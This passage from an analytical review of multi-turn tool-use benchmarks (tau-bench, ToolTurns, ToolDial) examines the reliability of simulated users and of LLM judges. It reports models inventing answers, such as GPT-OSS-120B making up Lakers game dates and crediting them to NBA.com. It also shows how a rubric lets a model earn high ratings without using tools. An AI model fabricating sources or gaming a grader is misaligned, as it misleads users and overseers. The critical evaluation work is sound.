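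The criticism has some basis. Every task has exactly one correct final database, and its annotation lists the changes that produce it. An agent also has little room to correct a bad change, because the shop's rules allow it to return or exchange a delivered order only once. If it exchanges one item and then learns that the user wants to exchange another from the same order, it can't make the second exchange. But that restriction is the shop's policy, and a human employee would face it too.

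Yao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the final state has a different weakness. An agent that returns the bottle without the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but can still get full marks.

### How much does the simulated user change the score?

A simulated user can forget its instructions, make things up or end the conversation too early. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes it as "part of the measuring apparatus", so these errors make the test results less reliable.

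Jain and Sandhu measured the effect by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changing only the model that played the user. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether each simulated user had followed its private instructions. Both scores are percentages averaged over the four domains.

| Model playing the user | GPT-5.5's score | Conversations in which the user followed its instructions |
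|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4 | 59.9 |

The agent's score varies by 15.2 points, although half of that range comes from GPT-5.4 mini alone. On the retail tasks the range is 29.8 points, which is far too large to be chance. A high score for the agent also doesn't show that the user followed its instructions. GPT-5.5 did better with the Qwen model, which often broke its instructions, than with Gemma-31B, which usually followed them.

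The simulated users' most common fault was telling the agent things before it asked. One opened a support call by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Faults of this kind changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations with such users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. These conversations therefore didn't test whether the agent can find out what is missing, which is a main reason to simulate a user.

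These fidelity figures are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, and only one researcher checked a sample by hand. The user failed to take a required action in 54 telecom conversations, but still met every criterion in 23 of them.

Simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that testing with simulated users misrepresents how hard some tasks are and that results differ between demographic groups, although it tested only GPT-4o as the agent.

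In one reply, Yao and colleagues argue that real customers are also confused or careless, and that a good agent should cope. That is fair when a simulated customer accepts the wrong lamp without checking it, but not when the simulator abandons its own goal, because the correct final database is defined on the assumption that the goal stays the same. Jain and Sandhu found that this kind of fault was much rarer than early disclosure but cut the agent's success rate by about 51 points.

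Better design can reduce the errors. When ToolSandbox's simulator knew only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of conversations and broke its instructions in 6.2%. Telling it what the user does and doesn't know, and adding example dialogues, reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. In τ²-bench, the phone itself limits what the user can plausibly say. Human reviewers found user errors in 16% of the telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Errors that made the task impossible fell less clearly, from 6 in 50 retail conversations to 3 in 50 telecom ones, which could be chance. (A caption in the paper says that telecom had no such errors, but the table below it lists the three.)

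Another reply is that an imperfect simulator may still rank agents fairly. ToolSandbox's simulator had an error rate of about 8% with each of three agents, so it probably didn't favor one of them by much. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which adds a user to AppWorld's simulated apps, reports that GPT-5.5's two completion scores varied little with the model playing the user (standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points). This seems to conflict with Jain and Sandhu's results for the same agent, but the user in AppWorld-UL may have less influence if it mainly answers questions when the agent is stuck.

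Checks of single replies are weaker evidence. For *COMPASS* (2025), outside annotators rated 198 replies from 45 conversations, and the researchers concluded that the simulator followed its script reliably. But a reply can be clear and natural and still reveal too much too soon. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore tests the measures of simulator quality and proposes a combination that detects a broader range of failures than the existing measures it examined.

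Simulated users are good enough for quick, repeatable comparisons between agents, provided every agent talks to the same simulator. An agent's score with a simulator is much weaker evidence of how often it would satisfy real customers.

### One bad turn or a failed conversation?

Averages over turns can make a model look far more useful than it is. On MTU-Bench's hard set, GPT-4 got 55.8% of turns right on average but completed none of the 31 dialogues without an error. Even a model that had a 90% chance of getting each turn right, independently of the others, would complete 59% of five-turn dialogues and 35% of ten-turn ones without an error.

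Scoring only the whole conversation has the opposite problem. In a live conversation, one failed turn can spoil everything after it. An agent that books the wrong train and then handles every later message well gets the same zero as one that does nothing. That score may be right for the customer, who still has the wrong ticket, but it doesn't show a developer which turn caused the failure or whether the later turns would otherwise have gone well.

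Milestones give some of that information, but people have to write them for every task. Barres and colleagues found a way to separate two causes of failure with less work. They repeated the telecom tasks without a user, giving the agent a summary of the problem and control of the phone as well as the account. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. GPT-4.1 had failed about 66% of the tasks with a user, so roughly a quarter of its failures came from having to work through another person. It still failed almost half of the tasks when it worked alone.

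## How do models do when ToolBench's tools are used in a conversation?

The conversational tests described so far have far fewer tools than ToolBench, whose own tasks involve no conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests models in live conversations that use ToolBench's tools. It has 2,620 problems that draw on 1,827 tools and 11,004 APIs. A language model plays the user, opening each problem with a request too vague to act on and continuing with two follow-ups.

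### Withholding the details

Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to put every parameter into the request. Gholami and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini write requests that leave out details a call would need. They took sets of tools from ToolBench's I1, I2 and I3 groups, added every API that those tools offer, and gave the model the documentation. The requests it wrote sound natural and mention no tool. For each request, it also wrote two to four keywords that supply the missing details, such as a city or a month.

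The model under test receives the request and an average of 26.5 APIs, but not the keywords. Besides calling APIs, it can use `message_user` to ask the user a question and `finish` to submit an answer. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, plays the user. When the tested model asks a question, Qwen3-32B includes the relevant keywords in its reply. When the tested model submits an answer, Qwen3-32B writes the next request, which has to build on the conversation and be answerable with a single API. Qwen3-32B can read the visible messages and the API documentation, but not the tested model's calls or their results.

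API responses come from StableToolBench's cache, or from a simulator if the cache lacks the call. The simulator is Qwen3-32B, which also simulates the user.

Before a user message enters the conversation, Qwen checks it for eleven faults, such as repeating an earlier request, ignoring what the assistant said or attributing invented facts to the assistant. If it finds any, it rewrites the message. In a separate trial, Qwen rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages. A check using fixed rules found 335 faults in the originals and 197 in the rewrites. Human annotators, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewrite in 76 of 120 pairs. Rewriting helped most when the original had ignored the assistant or failed to move the task forward. Annotators showed no clear preference when the only fault flagged was a reused sentence pattern, and they preferred the original for 14 of 19 messages flagged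 as too wordy.

These results show that rewriting improves some messages, but they don't establish that the simulated user is realistic. Gholami and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate whole conversations. The simulated users scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for human-written dialogues from API-Bank, which they attribute partly to the simulated conversations being longer. Since the simulated users scored higher than the human-written ones, the ratings can't be a good measure of realism.

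### Nine attempts at one Lakers question

In problem 2610, the user has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The keywords are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The model has 48 APIs from a basketball service, a web search tool and a database of cities. The basketball service is unreliable in this environment and returns errors, games from past seasons or another team's games.

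Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model from Google, asked which sport or game the user meant. The simulated user revealed all four keywords in one reply instead of gradually, as it was supposed to. Gemma then ignored a list of Milwaukee Bucks games from the basketball service, searched the web and reported a game against the Boston Celtics on 31 October 2024. The judge passed this answer because the date matched the search result. But the tests probably took place in 2026, long after this "upcoming" game, because another of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, was released on 28 May 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

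Without asking the user anything, GPT-4o mini found a supposed playoff game on 10 July 2026 and presented it as the answer. The simulated user corrected it, and more calls to the basketball service failed. The user then said it had looked up the date itself and named a game against the Sacramento Kings that appears nowhere else in the conversation. The checker missed this, and the later requests built on the invented game.

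GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, asked the right question but then made up dates for three home games and credited them to NBA.com. The user, who could not see the tool responses, believed the model and asked follow-up questions about the first game, including the food at its fan festival.

Opus 4.8 asked for the sport, team and dates, and found a season opener on 5 October 2026, but said it could not confirm the starting time. The judge failed it because the user had asked for both the date and the time. Its partial answer therefore got the same score as GPT-OSS's made-up answer, and both scored lower than Gemma's answer, which gave an outdated game.

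Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-27B passed all three requests. The comparison is not exact, because the models received the same opening request but each model's follow-ups depended on its own conversation.

### Fewer than two conversations in five

GPT-OSS-120B also judges whether the model fully met the user's need in each request. The table shows, in percent, the share of requests that passed, the share of conversations in which all three requests passed, and the pass rate at each position in the conversation. The last column is a separate quality rating from 0 to 1.

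| | Requests | All three | Opening | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5 | 36.4 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5 | 33.9 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0 | 29.0 | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 0.709 |
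| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.9 | 29.3 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0 | 25.1 | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 0.693 |

Opus 4.8 did best on both counts, but it completed only 39.8% of conversations. If its successes were independent, a 69.6% pass rate would give 0.696³, or 34%. The actual figure is higher because successes and failures cluster. In some problems a broken tool makes every request fail, and a model that finds the right tool early can use it again. The clustering is stronger for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini completed 26.0% of conversations, compared with the 18% expected if its successes were independent.

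The two best open models, GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4, came within about two points of Opus on single requests. They finished only 0.4 points apart, although GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and Gemma 4 has 31 billion.

*ToolTurns* came out in November 2026 but did not test the strongest models available by then. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists two newer Opus models, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes Fable 5.2 as the company's most capable model for technical work. Three of the four proprietary models tested were OpenAI's cheaper "mini" versions. The best score among the nine models tested, 39.8%, therefore understates what AI could do by then.

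### Why the quality ratings favor a different model

The judge also rated each conversation on five aspects: correctness (30% of the total), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%). GPT-5.4 mini came first on this rating but second to last on completed requests. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.23, which, with nine models, is hardly distinguishable from zero.

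GPT-5.4 mini makes few API calls, which raises its rating. It averaged 3.6 per conversation, compared with 7.2 for Opus and 17.4 for GLM-5.2. It handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling any API, and passed only 44.3% of those.

Under the judge's instructions, a model can earn a high rating without calling any tools. A conversation without tool calls gets full marks for efficiency "even if tools should have been used". It also gets full marks for consistency, since there are no tool results to contradict, and for correctness if the model doesn't claim to rely on tools in its answer. Only the relevance score is zero. If these rules are applied literally, a model that asks one sensible question and then gives up would score 0.80, which is higher than the average scores of seven of the nine models.

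In problem 140, the user wants to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the list of phone brands stops at Lenovo, so no model can find Samsung's ID number. GPT-5.4 mini fetched the list twice and gave up. It got a quality rating of 0.925 but failed all three requests. Opus guessed ID numbers, got useless results, said the database was unreliable and described the phone from memory. It was rated 0.60 but passed all three. That pass is questionable as a test of tool use because the facts didn't come from a tool, though many users would prefer Opus's answer.

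Neither measure is right in every case, but the ratings are a poor substitute for checking whether the user got an answer. In 63 conversations, GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 0.9 even though it failed every request.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

When the judge grades a follow-up, it is shown only the calls made for that request. In one conversation, an API reported that a wallet held 2.5 ETH and 3,000 USDC, two cryptocurrencies. The user then asked for a breakdown, a second API returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge wrongly marked them as fabricated, although Gemma should arguably have mentioned that the two APIs disagreed.

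This kind of mistake can only lower scores on follow-ups, so it could explain some of the decline in all nine models. Gholami and colleagues did not measure the effect, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Claims of unsupported content appear in the judge's explanations for 16.5% of failed follow-ups and 7.3% of failed opening requests. That is about 6.7% of all follow-ups and 2.3% of all opening requests. If missing evidence caused the whole difference, it would explain 4.4 points of the average 8.5-point drop.

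By that estimate, about half of the decline would remain, though the keyword search used for these counts may have missed some cases. GPT-5.4 mini's drop of about 2 points could disappear entirely. Even a real decline wouldn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on, because the follow-ups are different requests, written by a different model and sometimes based on invented facts.

GPT-OSS was both a judge and a contestant in ToolTurns, so it might have favored itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge of computer code. It was about six times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. They found no such bias when it judged medical conversations. It is unclear which result applies to ToolTurns, but GPT-OSS came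 last, so favoritism can't have made it win.

GPT-OSS may have come last mainly because of a formatting fault. In 56.1% of its conversations, it wrote an answer as plain text instead of calling `finish`. The request then stayed open, so the user kept talking and the judge graded the last answer. This makes its score the least reliable of the nine.

Gholami and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and got a kappa of 0.68. The formula for this measure of agreement beyond chance is:

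κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the human each pass 60% of requests. Chance agreement is then 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and a kappa of 0.68 means they agree on about 85%. This agreement is high enough to separate the top three models from the bottom three, but not to say that Opus is better than GLM-5.2. The score for whole conversations is less reliable because it depends on three verdicts. If disagreements were independent, the judge and the human would disagree on at least one verdict in nearly four conversations in ten.

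The simulated API responses are a bigger problem for the absolute scores. A filter fails a request if the APIs returned only descriptions of themselves instead of data. It applied to 20 of 70,740 requests, and Gholami and colleagues conclude that gaps in the cache do not account for the failure rates. But the filter catches only that fault and would miss the Bucks games, the shortened brand list and the error "Failed to generate fake response", all of which made tasks harder or impossible.

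Real people might also be harder to serve, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users inflate success rates. Broken tools lower ToolTurns' scores and an easy simulated user raises them, so 69.6% is not a usable estimate of how often Opus would satisfy a real customer.

The difference between quality and success is better supported, because part of the evidence needs no judge: a program can count how often a model gives up. Opus gave up in 0.1% of its `finish` calls and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.9%. Across the nine models, those that gave up more often generally succeeded less often (a rank correlation of −0.93). The gap between passing one request and passing all three also appears for every model, and it is too large for a few wrong verdicts to explain.

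### ToolDial's recorded conversations

Shim, Seo and colleagues (2025) had already built conversations from RapidAPI's services in *ToolDial*, but as fixed transcripts. They linked APIs wherever one's output could serve as another's input, and had GPT-4o write 11,111 dialogues around single APIs or linked pairs. In many of them, the user can't supply a value such as a tournament's ID number, so the assistant has to find another API that returns it. ToolBench's requests often lack this dependence between calls, and a ToolTurns follow-up is supposed to need only one API.

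At each step, the tested model reads the transcript so far and chooses its next action, such as asking for a detail, suggesting a service or making a call. A program compares the action with the recorded one, and separately checks the API and the parameter values. Without the correct earlier actions in its prompt, GPT-4o chose the recorded action 63.7% of the time. It was especially bad at recognizing when to ask for a missing detail, with an F1 of 14.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ToolDial reached 78.4% on the same measure.

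Sometimes an action other than the one recorded as correct is also good. When a user turns down a suggested service, the correct action in ToolDial is to report failure and stop. All four GPT models scored zero on this action, often because they asked what the user wanted instead. Shim and colleagues call that somewhat reasonable, but it broke the instructions in the prompt. In ToolTurns, the same question would have continued the conversation.

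The trained Llama model handled 77.1% of user messages correctly, but only 28.3% of whole dialogues. With about 4.5 user messages per dialogue, independent errors would give about 31%, so the errors don't appear to cluster in the same dialogues, as they did when clustering raised Opus's score in ToolTurns. This may be because a transcript continues as if the model had answered correctly, whereas in a live conversation a mistake such as an invented Lakers game can affect everything the user asks next.
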